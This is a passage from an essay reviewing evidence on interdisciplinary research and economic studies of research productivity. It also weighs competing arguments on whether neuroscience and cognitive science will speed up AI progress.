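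The penalty for a broad topic also shrank when the references were broad. Xiang and colleagues estimate that it fell by nearly half for a manuscript whose references were one standard deviation broader than average, and almost disappeared at two standard deviations. One possible reason is that editors send a paper on a broad topic to reviewers from several disciplines, and each reviewer expects to see their own literature cited. If so, some interdisciplinary reference lists reflect an effort to satisfy reviewers more than any use of outside ideas. The 28 journals that the publisher classes as interdisciplinary or lists under several subjects favoured both kinds of breadth, while single-subject journals were less likely to accept manuscripts with either.

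The analysis covers only 128,950 of 224,259 submissions, because the researchers needed a public record of each manuscript to score it. Rejected papers that never appeared anywhere have no such record, so the real penalty for broad topics may be larger. Submission data also exclude projects that scientists abandoned or never began. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues similarly note that writers often describe the discoveries from interdisciplinary laboratories at what was then the Rockefeller Institute, but seldom the Rockefeller Foundation's unsuccessful programmes in human biology in the 1920s and human ecology in the 1940s.

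### One mind or a team

A funder who wants AI to draw on neuroscience can train individuals in both subjects or put specialists from each in the same team. Risha, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The Death of Renaissance Scientist*, compared the two approaches across 2.3 million scientists and 292 fields. They called someone a specialist if at least half of that person's papers were in one field, and a generalist otherwise. By this definition, 82 percent of scientists remained one or the other throughout their careers. The study compared interdisciplinary teams made up entirely of specialists with those made up entirely of generalists.

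Teams of generalists had 31 percent higher odds than specialist teams of writing a paper in the top 5 percent for disruption, equivalent to a chance of about 6.4 percent instead of 5 percent. Their odds were 84 percent higher when the study used 19 broad disciplines instead of 292 fields. As the number of fields rose from three to ten, specialist teams' chance of a highly disruptive paper fell from 5.5 to 4.3 percent, while generalist teams' chance held steady. In another version of the study, with a slightly different sample, both kinds of team became less disruptive as they added fields. Generalists were ahead in both versions, but it is less certain that they can add fields without becoming less disruptive.

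Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, used a better measure, because simply counting a person's fields favours people who publish a lot. They fitted each career to the curve

F = N^β

where N is the number of papers written so far, F is the number of fields they cover, and β is the rate at which the person moves into new fields. (The real curves also have a constant multiplier.) Herbert Simon, who worked in psychology, economics and computer science, had a β of 0.72, and the particle physicist Giovanni Abbiendi had one of 0.23. On this curve, someone like Simon has covered about 28 fields after 100 papers, and someone like Abbiendi about three.

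Disruptive papers became rarer with age in every group, but scientists with a high β were more likely to write them at every stage. Late in their careers, they were about as likely to do so as specialists were at the start. The more fields a paper cited, the less likely it was to be highly disruptive, but among papers citing the same number of fields, teams of generalists still did best. Lin, Risha and colleagues conclude that moving between fields helps people let go of the literature they trained on, but citing more fields does not.

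This explanation is plausible, but both studies depend on the disruption index. Risha and colleagues did not control for the length of reference lists, so their specialist teams may score lower partly because they cite more. Comparing papers that cite equal numbers of fields partly corrects for this, since papers that cite more fields usually have longer lists. The direction of cause is also unclear, because scientists with secure jobs and a record of original work may be freer to change subject.

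Citation counts give weaker support. Shi and Evans found that scientists with unusual careers wrote more highly cited papers, but teams that published far from their usual journals did better still. In *Exploring the Role of Interdisciplinarity in Physics* (2019), a study of 7,303 physicists, the more interdisciplinary ones received more citations. But they also published more papers, and each additional paper is another chance to enter a new subfield.

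If generalists do have an advantage, there may be too few of them. In the economic model in *Specialists and Generalists* (2011), anyone who enters a second field has to spend time learning its literature and jargon, while much of the benefit goes to others. The pivot penalty adds to that burden. Risha and colleagues found that the share of generalists fell from about 55 percent in the 1960s to 40 percent in the 2010s. The model suggests that subsidies for broad training could help, but it gives no estimate of how many more breakthroughs would result.

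### Slower work and later recognition

The productivity study that Xiang and colleagues cite is *Prominent but Less Productive* (2017), by Erin Leahey, Christine Beckman and Taryn Stanko. They followed almost 900 scientists at US research centres and their 32,000 articles. Scientists whose work crossed fields received more citations but published fewer papers. Working across fields takes more effort, and the papers may also face more obstacles in review. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues list difficulties for teams, including the lack of a common vocabulary, different norms about methods and the work of administering projects across several institutions. Lin, Risha and colleagues likewise found that generalists published fewer papers a year than specialists throughout their careers.

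If the advantage that Risha and colleagues found is real, a generalist team's paper is about 29 percent more likely to be highly disruptive. Generalist teams would then produce more such papers per year unless their total output were at least about 22 percent lower. None of these studies reports the number of breakthroughs per scientist per year.

Interdisciplinary research may also take longer to fund. Lindell Bromham, Russell Dinnage and Xia Hua found in 2016 that the more interdisciplinary a grant proposal was, the less likely it was to win funding. A later study by Seeber and colleagues, which Xiang and colleagues cite, found a smaller disadvantage when no disciplinary panel judged the proposals. Part of any delay therefore comes from how funders organise their reviews, which they could change without knowing whether interdisciplinary work is better.

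Papers that cross fields also take longer to gain recognition. Wang, Thijs and Glänzel measured the delay by calculating what share of its 13-year citations a paper had received by the end of each year. They averaged the shares for the first 12 years and subtracted the result from 1. A paper that receives all its citations in the first year scores 0, and one that receives the same number every year scores 0.5. One standard deviation more disparity raised the score by 0.0099. Multiplying by 12 converts this into years, so the average citation arrived about 0.12 years, or six weeks, later. For a paper two standard deviations above average in disparity, the delay would be only about three months.

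This delay is much shorter than talk of neglected interdisciplinary work suggests, although it describes typical papers and a few may wait decades. It was still long enough to reverse the result for distant fields between three years and 13, so an evaluation soon after a convergence programme ends is likely to undervalue the programme.

### Experiments on bringing scientists together

Scientists who collaborate widely tend to publish more, but *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (2026) reports that some of this link comes from productivity leading to collaboration, presumably because productive people attract collaborators. Similarly, *Research Collaborations Within and Across Disciplines in NIH-Funded Atlas Programs* (2026), which covers three US programmes that map human cells and tissues, found that papers joining researchers from different parts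 of a programme received more citations, but this may be because stronger groups find it easier to recruit partners elsewhere.

Better evidence comes from cases where something other than their own choice brought scientists together. In *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (2018), the economist Christian Catalini studied laboratories on the Jussieu campus in Paris, where asbestos removal forced them to move into whatever space was available. Laboratories that ended up in the same place became 3.5 times as likely to do research together. In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (2017), Kevin Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned researchers at Harvard Medical School to 90-minute sessions where they could learn about each other's work. Two researchers who attended the same session were 75 percent more likely to apply for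 a grant together.

So a funder can bring about collaborations that would not have happened otherwise, sometimes cheaply. Neither study shows that the extra collaborations led to breakthroughs, and neither was designed to compare partners from different fields with partners from the same field.

*The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) found that using AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI system for predicting the shapes of proteins, raised structural biologists' rate of collaboration with computer scientists by only 0.48 percent. It had no significant effect on their collaboration with other disciplines. AlphaFold changed structural biology, yet most of its users didn't need a computer scientist as a co-author. Similarly, AI researchers may be able to use a finding from neuroscience without a neuroscientist on the team.

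### Convergence in brain research

Brain science is the closest existing test of the convergence that some people want for AI, because it has attracted large programmes meant to join biology with computing. In *Grand challenges and emergent modes of convergence science* (2021), Alexander Petersen, Mohammed Ahmed and Ioannis Pavlidis distinguished two ways of crossing fields, bringing together authors from different disciplines and combining distant topics. Papers that did both received 16 percent more citations than papers that did neither. Mixed teams were especially important when the topics were far apart.

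Papers that combined topics without a matching mix of specialists nevertheless became about 3 percent more common each year, growing faster than papers by mixed teams. Petersen, Ahmed and Pavlidis call this a shortcut, and suspect that competition for funding from the large brain programmes launched around 2013 encouraged it. If so, a funder who pays for convergence may get more papers on interdisciplinary topics instead of more teams that combine expertise. Their preference for mixed teams also conflicts with the case for generalists, but they counted citations while the study favouring generalists used the disruption index, so both could be right about what they measured.

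Europe's Human Brain Project was among the largest of these programmes. It began in 2013 under the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who hoped to simulate a whole human brain on a supercomputer. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter against its direction and management, after the organisers cut the cognitive neuroscience part from the core plan. Mediators recommended reforms, the leadership changed, and the project shifted to building shared tools. It ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. It had produced detailed brain atlases, simulation software and a research platform called EBRAINS, but had not simulated a whole human brain.

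One project can't show that convergence fails, and many critics objected to its goal and management rather than to the mixing of fields. They wanted the project to include more cognitive science. But its record is evidence against the idea that enough money and enough disciplines will produce a planned breakthrough on schedule. The project may still have sped up later work by giving neuroscientists better tools, but nobody can observe how brain research would have gone without it.

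### What a causal test would need

The missing comparison is with similar scientists who did not cross fields. Xiang and colleagues doubt that even an ideal experiment could randomly make manuscripts interdisciplinary without changing them in other ways. Randomising partners would be easier. A funder could recruit scientists willing to work with either kind of partner, randomly assign each one a partner from the same field or another, and give every pair the same money and time. If only the interdisciplinary projects received grants, the experiment would mostly measure the effect of money.

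The funder would have to count results per pair and per year, including projects that produced nothing, because a hit rate per published paper doesn't account for slow or abandoned work. Experts from several fields should judge the results without knowing which group a pair belonged to. They would also have to wait ten years or more to do so, because Wang, Thijs and Glänzel found opposite effects at three years and at 13.

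The greatest obstacle to a trial is the number of papers it would need. Suppose that 5 percent of ordinary papers become hits and that crossing fields raises this to 6 percent. A trial would need about 8,000 papers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. If "breakthrough" means one paper in a thousand, detecting the same relative gain would take about 430,000 papers in each group. UKRI's pilot made 68 awards. A feasible trial would therefore have to use a more common outcome, such as whether pairs of researchers from two fields solve a problem set in advance by the funder faster than pairs from one field.

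## Are ideas getting harder to find?

Borrowing ideas from other fields becomes more attractive when researchers need more work each year to make the same progress within their own field, even if a borrowed idea is no more likely to succeed than before. Economists have argued for a decade about whether research is getting harder in this way. They wanted to explain economic growth and paid little attention to research across fields, but their results help in estimating how much such research could add.

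### Eighteen times as many researchers

The best-known case that research is getting harder comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They define research productivity as

growth rate of a technology / effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is total spending on research and development (R&D) divided by a scientist's wage, which gives the number of scientists that firms could hire with all of that money. For example, an industry that spent $20 million in 1950, when scientists earned $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when they earned $80,000, had 1,000 effective researchers in both years.

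The most famous example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, a steady growth rate of about 35 percent a year. Between 1971 and 2014, the effective number of researchers working to sustain that growth rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell by about 7 percent a year. Yields of the main US crops grew by about 1.5 percent a year from 1969 to 2009, while research on them grew between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop.

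For the whole US economy, Bloom and colleagues measure technology by total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given quantity of labour, equipment and other inputs. Research effort has risen about 20-fold since the 1930s, yet productivity growth has slowed. They estimate that US research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country would have to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate.

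The economist Matt Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, collected similar findings from elsewhere. Boeing and Hünermund repeated the analysis of companies for Germany and China and found a decline in both, much steeper in China. A master's thesis found the same pattern in machine learning. But wheat and cotton breeders kept yields growing steadily for long periods with roughly constant effort, and German information services gained more productivity per researcher in 2006–2015 than in the decade before.

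### The idea production function

Bloom and colleagues take their measure from a model of how fast a technology improves:

dA/dt = θ S^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and dA/dt is how much it rises per year. S is research effort. θ covers everything else that makes researchers more or less productive, such as good institutions. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

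(dA/dt) / A = θ S^λ A^(−β)

The exponent λ describes how the number of new ideas grows with the number of researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. If it is 0.75, they produce only about 1.7 times as many, because some of them duplicate one another's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes".

The exponent β describes how much harder progress becomes as the technology advances. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology growing at the same percentage rate forever. If β is 1, the same researchers add a constant absolute amount each year, so the percentage rate falls. If β is above 1, the absolute gains shrink too.

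When growth is steady, λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of the technology. Research effort on chips rose 18-fold over 43 years, or 6.7 percent a year, while transistor density grew about 35 percent a year. If λ is 1, β for chips is therefore 6.7 / 35, or about 0.2. For the whole economy, if productivity grows by about 1.5 percent a year while research productivity falls by about 5 percent, β is a little over 3. With these values, each doubling of transistor density raised the effort needed to sustain Moore's Law by only about 14 percent, while doubling the productivity of the whole economy would raise the effort needed to sustain its growth about tenfold. Chips are among the milder cases when measured per unit of progress.

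### A fixed percentage or a fixed amount

Some critics reject the idea that constant research effort should deliver constant percentage growth. *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Clancy's review for the OECD, illustrates the dispute with a simplified case. From 1980 to 2008, US agricultural research stayed roughly constant and corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year. As yields rose from roughly 100 bushels to about 150, their annual growth rate fell from 1.5 to 1 percent. Bloom and colleagues would call this a decline in research productivity, while their critics would say that researchers found as much as ever. In the equation, β is 1 for this case, and the two sides disagree about whether 1 or 0 should count as "no harder".

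Clancy defends measuring progress in percentage terms. The same number of researchers should achieve more each year as the economy grows, because they get faster computers, better instruments and more knowledge to build on. If they add only the same amount each year, something is offsetting those advantages. Forecasting when a technology will reach a given level doesn't require settling the definition, because both sides accept that the same percentage gain takes more researchers than it used to.

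Another objection is that Bloom and colleagues measure the wrong output. Crop scientists also breed plants that resist pests and drought, and chip engineers also reduce energy use. Clancy accepts this but doubts it fully explains the measured fall in research productivity. For corn research to have stayed equally productive while effort rose sixfold to 20-fold, the share aimed at yields would have had to fall by 83 to 95 percent. For chips, the share aimed at packing in transistors would have had to fall from 100 percent in 1970 to about 5 percent in 2015.

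### New technologies in place of old ones

Guzey and Rischel raise the objection that matters most for crossing fields, in a 2021 critique that Clancy reviews. They argue that most progress comes from new kinds of technology rather than improvements to existing ones, as when people invented cars instead of breeding faster horses. Each technology could run into diminishing returns while research as a whole stayed just as productive, provided that inventors kept opening new areas. *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* (2022), an essay in the magazine Works in Progress, compares this to music, where progressive rock no longer produces much that is new but other genres do.

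Bloom and colleagues have some evidence against the idea that new research areas make up for exhausted ones. Medicine has moved through antibiotics, chemotherapy, gene therapy and mRNA vaccines, each a new kind of treatment that drew on knowledge from outside the clinic. Yet the years of life saved per clinical trial fell over the long run, despite rising in some periods, mostly before 1990. Research productivity also declined in whole companies and the whole economy, where the figures include the gains from new technologies.

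These broader measures are also weaker evidence. A company can increase its sales by entering a larger market without inventing anything. Clancy, citing the economist Dietrich Vollrath, notes that total factor productivity can slow because consumers spend more on services or workers move house less often. The figures on medicine are better evidence, but one field is not enough to show that new areas never compensate for old ones.

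Measures of science itself mostly suggest a slowdown as well. Before the 1970s, nearly 90 percent of Nobel Prizes in the sciences rewarded discoveries published within the previous 20 years, compared with about half today. A larger backlog of deserving older work could also explain this change. Milojević counted the distinct phrases in equal-sized samples of paper titles and found that their number grew, at varying rates, from 1900 until about 2005 and has since declined. This decline fits the falling disruption scores, and the phrase count does not rely on citations.

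### Why research might be getting harder

The simplest explanation for falling research productivity is that researchers find the easy ideas first. Advocates of recombination would expect productivity to fall within fields for this reason, and would expect borrowing from other fields to help. But the easy combinations between fields would eventually run out too.

Duplicated effort is another explanation. The number of research teams has grown much faster than the number of problems widely considered important, so more teams may be racing towards the same result. In that case, a field would lose little if some of its researchers left to work on questions it shares with a neighbouring field. Duplication alone cannot explain the whole 18-fold fall, though, because λ would then have to be 0, meaning that 17 of every 18 researchers on Moore's Law were adding nothing.

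Institutions may also have become worse at using researchers. The Works in Progress essay attributes this mainly to academic incentives. Scientists compete for publications and citations, which were useful signs of quality until people began to aim for them. Some studies suggest that scientists also spend nearly half their time on grant applications. The essay also cites evidence that established figures hold a field back. When eminent life scientists die unexpectedly, their collaborators publish less, and outsiders who had stayed away enter the field and produce work that is disproportionately likely to have an impact.

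These incentives plausibly slow research at universities, but they do not explain the decline in the chip industry, where companies pay engineers for better chips, not citations. The essay presents them as possible causes and does not estimate how much of the decline each could explain. Clancy's OECD review lists others, including companies' retreat from basic science and the ageing of the scientific workforce, and concludes that nobody knows how much of the decline is due to nature and how much to institutions.

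### The burden of knowledge

The explanation most relevant to interdisciplinary work comes from Benjamin Jones, who is not the Jones of Bloom's team. His paper *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) argues that each generation must learn more than the last before it can add anything new, and that people can respond by training for longer or specialising more narrowly. Jones found that, over time, inventors were older at their first invention, specialised more, and worked in larger teams. He used a model to connect these trends to slower growth but did not test that link against data on output.

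As it takes longer to reach the frontier of a field, the need for mixed teams grows. Suppose a problem requires two fields, and reaching the frontier takes four years in each. One person could learn both in eight years, while two specialists could start after four. If training grows to seven years per field, one person needs 14 years and the pair needs seven, so the pair's head start grows from four years to seven.

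It also makes those teams expensive, because a project needs two salaries where one might have been enough. Measured research productivity therefore falls even if the idea is as good. The two specialists also have more to explain to each other, because each has spent longer learning things the other does not know. The alternatives to a team have become harder too, since the pivot penalty has grown and a smaller share of scientists are generalists. So the burden of knowledge makes combining fields more necessary and more difficult, and nobody has measured which effect is growing faster.

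### Counting patents instead of growth

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) object that Bloom and colleagues infer ideas from growth rather than observing them. By this method, anything that slows growth, such as regulation or weak competition, looks like a shortage of ideas. Fort and colleagues instead use patents to represent ideas, and ask separately how many patents firms get from their research and how much growth follows from those patents.

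Fort and colleagues linked US patents to census records of private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. They found the same divergence as Bloom and colleagues, with inflation-adjusted R&D spending tripling while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. But patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose about 50 percent. A firm that raised its R&D by 10 percent could expect about 2.5 percent more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.6 percent more by the 2010s. Fort and colleagues also ran 18 tests for a decline in patenting unrelated to how much research firms did, and found a clear long-run decline in only two.

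Earlier researchers found fewer patents per researcher, partly because many of them studied manufacturers or publicly listed companies. Fort and colleagues also found that patents per dollar among listed companies ended lower than they began. But both groups have become less representative, as listed companies' share of patents fell from 63 to 55 percent and manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 to 12 percent.

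Fort and colleagues found that growth in patents is now associated with more growth in sales per worker than it used to be. In 1977–1982, firms whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster had 1.2 points more growth in sales per worker. By 2012–2017 the difference was 3.7 points. The growth that patents do not account for declined. Fort and colleagues raise the possibility that firms now gain less from other firms' ideas. If so, the problem is in borrowing ideas, which convergence is meant to encourage, though they did not measure borrowing between fields.

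An essay in the magazine Asterisk blames the markets, citing evidence that less productive firms have been gaining market share from more productive ones, so good inventions spread more slowly. The essay also reports that the stock market now values the average patent less than it used to. The author takes this as a sign that markets reward inventions badly, but it could equally mean that the average invention is worth less, which would weaken the essay's argument.

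### Do patents count ideas?

Patent counts miss many ideas because companies keep some inventions secret and scientists publish most discoveries without patenting them. Patents also vary greatly in value, and companies may file more of them because the law or their legal strategy has changed.

Fort and colleagues tried to correct for quality by counting citations from other firms and breakthrough patents, defined as those whose text differs most from earlier patents while resembling later ones. Both counts per R&D dollar ended higher than they started, although breakthroughs rose steeply in the late 1980s and 1990s and then fell back. Fort and colleagues concede that patented ideas might be getting easier to find while more important unpatented ones get harder. The steady link between patents and growth reduces this worry for commercial inventions but does little to reduce it for scientific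 breakthroughs.

There is a deeper reason why both teams can be right. Fort and colleagues count new ideas per unit of research, while Bloom and colleagues count the growth rate per unit of research. These can move in opposite directions, as in this invented example:

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Existing ideas | 100 | 1,000 |
| Researchers | 10 | 30 |
| New ideas per year | 10 | 45 |
| New ideas per researcher | 1 | 1.5 |
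| Growth rate of ideas | 10% | 4.5% |
| Growth rate per researcher | 1% | 0.15% |

Each researcher finds 50 percent more ideas than before, and research productivity in Bloom's sense has fallen by 85 percent. In the equation, both results hold whenever β is between 0 and 1. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that more patents need not mean faster growth in patents. They add that the stock of US patents did grow faster over the period, but because R&D tripled, the stock's growth rate would also have had to triple to keep Bloom's measure constant.

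Supporters of Bloom's view can also cite physical measures that don't depend on patents, such as transistor density and crop yields. Slow markets could explain disappointing yields, if farmers were reluctant to buy better seeds, but they hardly explain why chip companies needed 18 times as many researchers to make the same percentage gain. Clancy, who wrote his review before the census study appeared, found few exceptions to the rule that constant percentage progress takes ever more research. He also warned that every study he reviewed used proxies for ideas, and that it is unclear how to count ideas themselves. His conclusion still seems right. A given percentage improvement usually takes more research than it used to, while the number of useful inventions per researcher may not have fallen.

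### What borrowed ideas could add

None of these economists recorded which ideas came from crossing fields, so their figures cannot show whether such ideas take less effort to find. Even if research within a field is getting harder, borrowing from other fields becomes relatively more attractive only if its difficulty rises more slowly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next advance takes ten researcher-years if specialists look within their field and 15 if they adapt an idea from outside. If the effort within the field doubles every 13 years and the effort of borrowing stays the same, borrowing takes less effort after about eight years. If the burden of knowledge makes both double at the same pace, borrowing always takes more.

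The decline in research productivity across the whole economy already reflects whatever scientists have gained by crossing fields. Productivity fell even as scientists cited work from more fields, though it might have fallen faster if they hadn't drawn on those fields.

Suppose that better use of other fields permanently made all research 10 percent more productive, which would raise θ in the equation by 10 percent. Growth would speed up, but researchers would then reach the harder ideas sooner, and growth would slow again. In general, long-run growth depends on how fast research effort grows (Jones 2021, *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*). If research effort must double every 13 years to sustain growth and λ is 1, the 10 percent gain would eventually bring every level of technology forward by 13 × log2(1.1), or about 1.8 years. Half of that head start would take about 13 years to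 build up.

The size of the head start depends on β. If ideas become harder to find only slowly, the faster growth lasts longer and the head start is larger. Fort and colleagues' more optimistic picture weakens the case that fields need outside ideas, but it also makes it more likely that a better way of doing research would bring benefits for a long time.

The evidence most favourable to convergence is the burst of breakthrough patents that accompanied the personal computer and the internet. Fort and colleagues read it as a sign that a new field can bring a surge of ideas before returns diminish again. They also cite Teng's finding that drug companies made up for a falling rate of discovery of new molecular building blocks by combining existing ones in new drugs. Both cases fit the view that new combinations can offset the exhaustion of ideas for a time. But the drug companies combined molecules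 within one industry, and nobody has checked whether the inventors behind the computing boom drew on more fields than other inventors did.

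## Two views on whether neuroscience and cognitive science will speed up AI

Nobody has measured how far ideas from other fields can offset the rising cost of research, so people who disagree about AI and the brain argue mostly from what brains can do and how AI has improved so far. Advocates of convergence say that brains still do things no machine can, so their workings must be worth copying. Sceptics answer that AI has improved by other means and will probably continue to. Neuroscientists are on both sides. In the Brain Inspired podcast episode *COSYNE 2024 Neuro-AI Panel* (2024), Anthony Zador and Alex Pouget still disagree about how neuroscience and AI relate, 20 years after co-founding COSYNE, a computational neuroscience conference.

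### What brains could teach machines

In a 2017 article, *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and three colleagues made the modern case that neuroscience can speed up AI. They expected brain research to suggest new algorithms and to validate ones that engineers already have. If neuroscientists find that the brain uses a method engineers have already invented, the engineers have a reason to keep improving it even when its early results disappoint. Validation addresses Weitzman's worry that researchers have far more possible ideas than they can work through. In an interview that CodeProject reposted, Hassabis pointed to the brain's several memory systems as a source of new ideas.

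Zador and colleagues base their 2026 argument on three weaknesses of current AI: it cannot act in the physical world, does not keep learning, and wastes energy and data. They think these weaknesses come from the systems' design, so making the same systems bigger is unlikely to fix them.

Zador and colleagues begin their discussion of physical action with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who noted in 1988 that chess is easy for computers and walking is hard, the reverse of what is true for people. Language models learn from text that people collected. A child who learns the word "heavy" has already spent months picking things up, while a language model has seen only which words appear near "heavy". Zador and colleagues expect more from systems that act, predict what will happen next and learn from their mistakes, as they believe the brain does. They also want engineers to design a robot's body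 and its controller together, because an animal's body reduces how much its nervous system has to control. Tendons, for instance, store and release energy as an animal runs.

A language model usually stops learning when its training ends. Training it on new material changes the same connections that hold its old knowledge, so it loses some of that knowledge. The brain seems to avoid this by using two stores. The hippocampus records single episodes after one or a few exposures. The cortex changes slowly, and during sleep the hippocampus replays episodes to it, so new facts mix gradually with old ones. Engineers have instead given language models longer inputs and the ability to look things up in documents. Zador and colleagues call these workarounds, since the model itself does not change. They are right about the mechanism, but the difference may not always matter, because an assistant that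 reads its own notes before each task behaves, for many purposes, as if it remembered.

Zador and colleagues estimate that training a frontier language model uses about 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity and that the brain runs on roughly 20 watts. At that power, a brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in 20 years, so training one model takes as much energy as the brains of about 14,000 people use while they grow up. This comparison slightly overstates the model's inefficiency, because a company trains a model once and copies it for millions of users, while every person has to learn afresh.

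Two differences explain much of the energy gap between brains and computers. First, computers keep memory and processing apart, and moving data between them takes far more energy than the arithmetic, whereas brains store and process information in the same place. Second, only about 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons are active at any moment, while a transformer calculates with billions of numbers at every step. Neuromorphic chips, which imitate neurons in silicon, save energy by computing only when a signal arrives. Cheaper computation would bring advanced AI sooner if money or electricity limits the size of training runs. Otherwise it would mainly make AI cheaper to use.

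In *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks*, a column for the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, Zador explains why animals can do many things well with little experience. Much of the learning has already happened through evolution, and the genome passes on the results. The human genome has about three billion letters, which would fit in less than a gigabyte, while the brain has something like 100 trillion connections. The genome can't list every connection, so it must hold compact rules for growing a network that is useful from the start. Zador calls this the genomic bottleneck and wants to give artificial networks a similar one, instead of starting them from random numbers. One possible reply is that engineers already have a substitute for evolution, because they train a model once on a huge body of text and it can then pick up a new task from a few examples.

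The column also shows how quickly lists of AI's weaknesses become outdated. Zador wrote in 2024 that AI was mediocre at planning over several time scales, but AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

### The case from cognitive science

Brenden Lake and three colleagues made a similar case in 2017, in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, but they drew on studies of how people think rather than on how neurons work. One of their examples was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. DeepMind's game-playing network practised for the equivalent of about 924 hours, while the human player it was compared with practised for about two. Lake and colleagues argued that people learn so fast because they already know a great deal. People expect objects to persist and to move in regular ways,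 assume that other creatures have goals, and build new concepts out of familiar parts. They can also switch at once to a new aim, such as getting the lowest possible score, while the network would have had to train again.

Language models have weakened this last point, since users can change a model's aim by typing a new instruction, but the gap in data remains. In the BabyLM Challenge, entrants compete to train language models on collections of words closer in size to what a child hears by the age of 13, according to The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* page. If an entrant matched a large model with that amount of data by building in something psychologists know about infants, it would be good evidence for Lake's side.

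Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) wrote a longer report on the workshop behind the paper by Zador and colleagues. The NSF convened the workshop in August 2025, and about seventy researchers and programme managers took part. Fellous and colleagues ask whether AI should begin with innate concepts of space, time, quantity and relations, and whether it should keep language separate from reasoning, as the human brain appears to. They offer no design that answers these questions.

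### The embodied Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed to judge machines by whether they could pass for a person in written conversation. The 2022 NeuroAI manifesto, which Zador also led, proposed an embodied Turing test. An artificial animal, either a robot or one in a simulated world, would pass if its behaviour were indistinguishable from that of the living species. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. Researchers could begin with simple animals such as worms and flies and work up to primates.

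The test rests on an argument about evolution. Animals have had some 500 million years to perfect perception and movement, while language appeared very recently. The manifesto's signatories infer that the older skills are harder, and that language and reasoning would be easier to add once machines had them. But AI systems became good at language and mathematics without being able to do what a squirrel does, so evolution's order is evidently not the only possible one.

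Fellous and colleagues nonetheless hypothesise that a body is necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, for general intelligence, mainly because every agreed example of a generally intelligent agent has one. But every agreed example also has cells, and nobody thinks cells are a requirement. An artificial squirrel would clearly be a step towards useful robots, but much less clearly a step towards an artificial scientist, so people who disagree about the test may simply want different things from AI.

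### What the advocates would build

Zador and colleagues set out a research programme with goals at three distances:

| | Within 5 years | 5 to 10 years | 10 to 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated brains | Rough copy of a mouse brain | Copy of a primate brain | Working copy of a human brain |
| Physical action | Robots that keep adjusting to new loads and terrain | Robots that share experience across a fleet | Robots that cope alone in unfamiliar human settings |
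| Learning | Several memory systems in one model | Evolved starting points in place of random ones | Agents that learn for years without forgetting |
| Efficiency | Smartphone chips reused in robots and medical devices | Chips that stack memory and processing together | A supercomputer that runs on less than a kilowatt |

The simulated brains would be based on connectomes, complete wiring diagrams of nervous systems. Neuroscientists have mapped the fruit fly connectome, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, and early simulations produce plausible patterns of movement. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons. Zador and colleagues cite the Human Genome Project as a precedent for beating long-term goals, but the Human Brain Project is a closer precedent, and it ended without producing a simulated human brain.

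We may also learn less from a wiring diagram of the brain than advocates hope. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* points out that we can know every connection in ChatGPT, but this hasn't given us an immediate or deep understanding of how it works. A map of a biological network may not bring that understanding either.

Advocates ask for fairly conventional institutions. Zador and colleagues want doctoral programmes that include time in laboratories outside the student's field, and fellowships that place AI researchers in neuroscience laboratories for one to three years. They want funders to back groups of laboratories rather than single investigators, and to make chip manufacturing affordable for universities. They also suggest passing on processors that companies discard. Fellous and colleagues think some projects may need an organisation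 on the scale of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) held a workshop in November 2024 on how the data and tools from its brain research programme could speed up work combining neuroscience and AI.

Scientists who move far from their earlier work tend to write less successful papers, and this pivot penalty could affect such fellowships. The proposal partly accounts for this by having fellows first apply AI tools they already know to neuroscience data, and only later bring ideas back to AI. Fellows would also move in groups, because Zador and colleagues think isolated newcomers rarely thrive.

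Investors have started to fund companies working on gaps that Zador and colleagues describe. Naveen Rao's Unconventional AI raised $475 million in 2025 to build a computer that approaches the energy efficiency of biology. Flapping Airplanes, a laboratory that opened in January 2026 with $180 million, aims to train capable models on far less data. Yann LeCun, who signed the 2022 manifesto, left Meta to found AMI Labs, which is developing models that learn to predict the physical world. These companies could close the gaps by engineering alone, so their success would not necessarily mean that brain research had helped.

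### The Bitter Lesson

Sceptics often point out that aeroplanes do not flap their wings. The 2022 manifesto replies that aeronautical engineers do not aim for "bird-level" flight, whereas many AI researchers do aim for human-level intelligence. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience* quotes this reply with approval and adds that the Wright brothers studied birds closely. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks biology is irrelevant, but engineers can aim to match what people achieve without copying how they do it, just as a calculator gets the same sums as an accountant.

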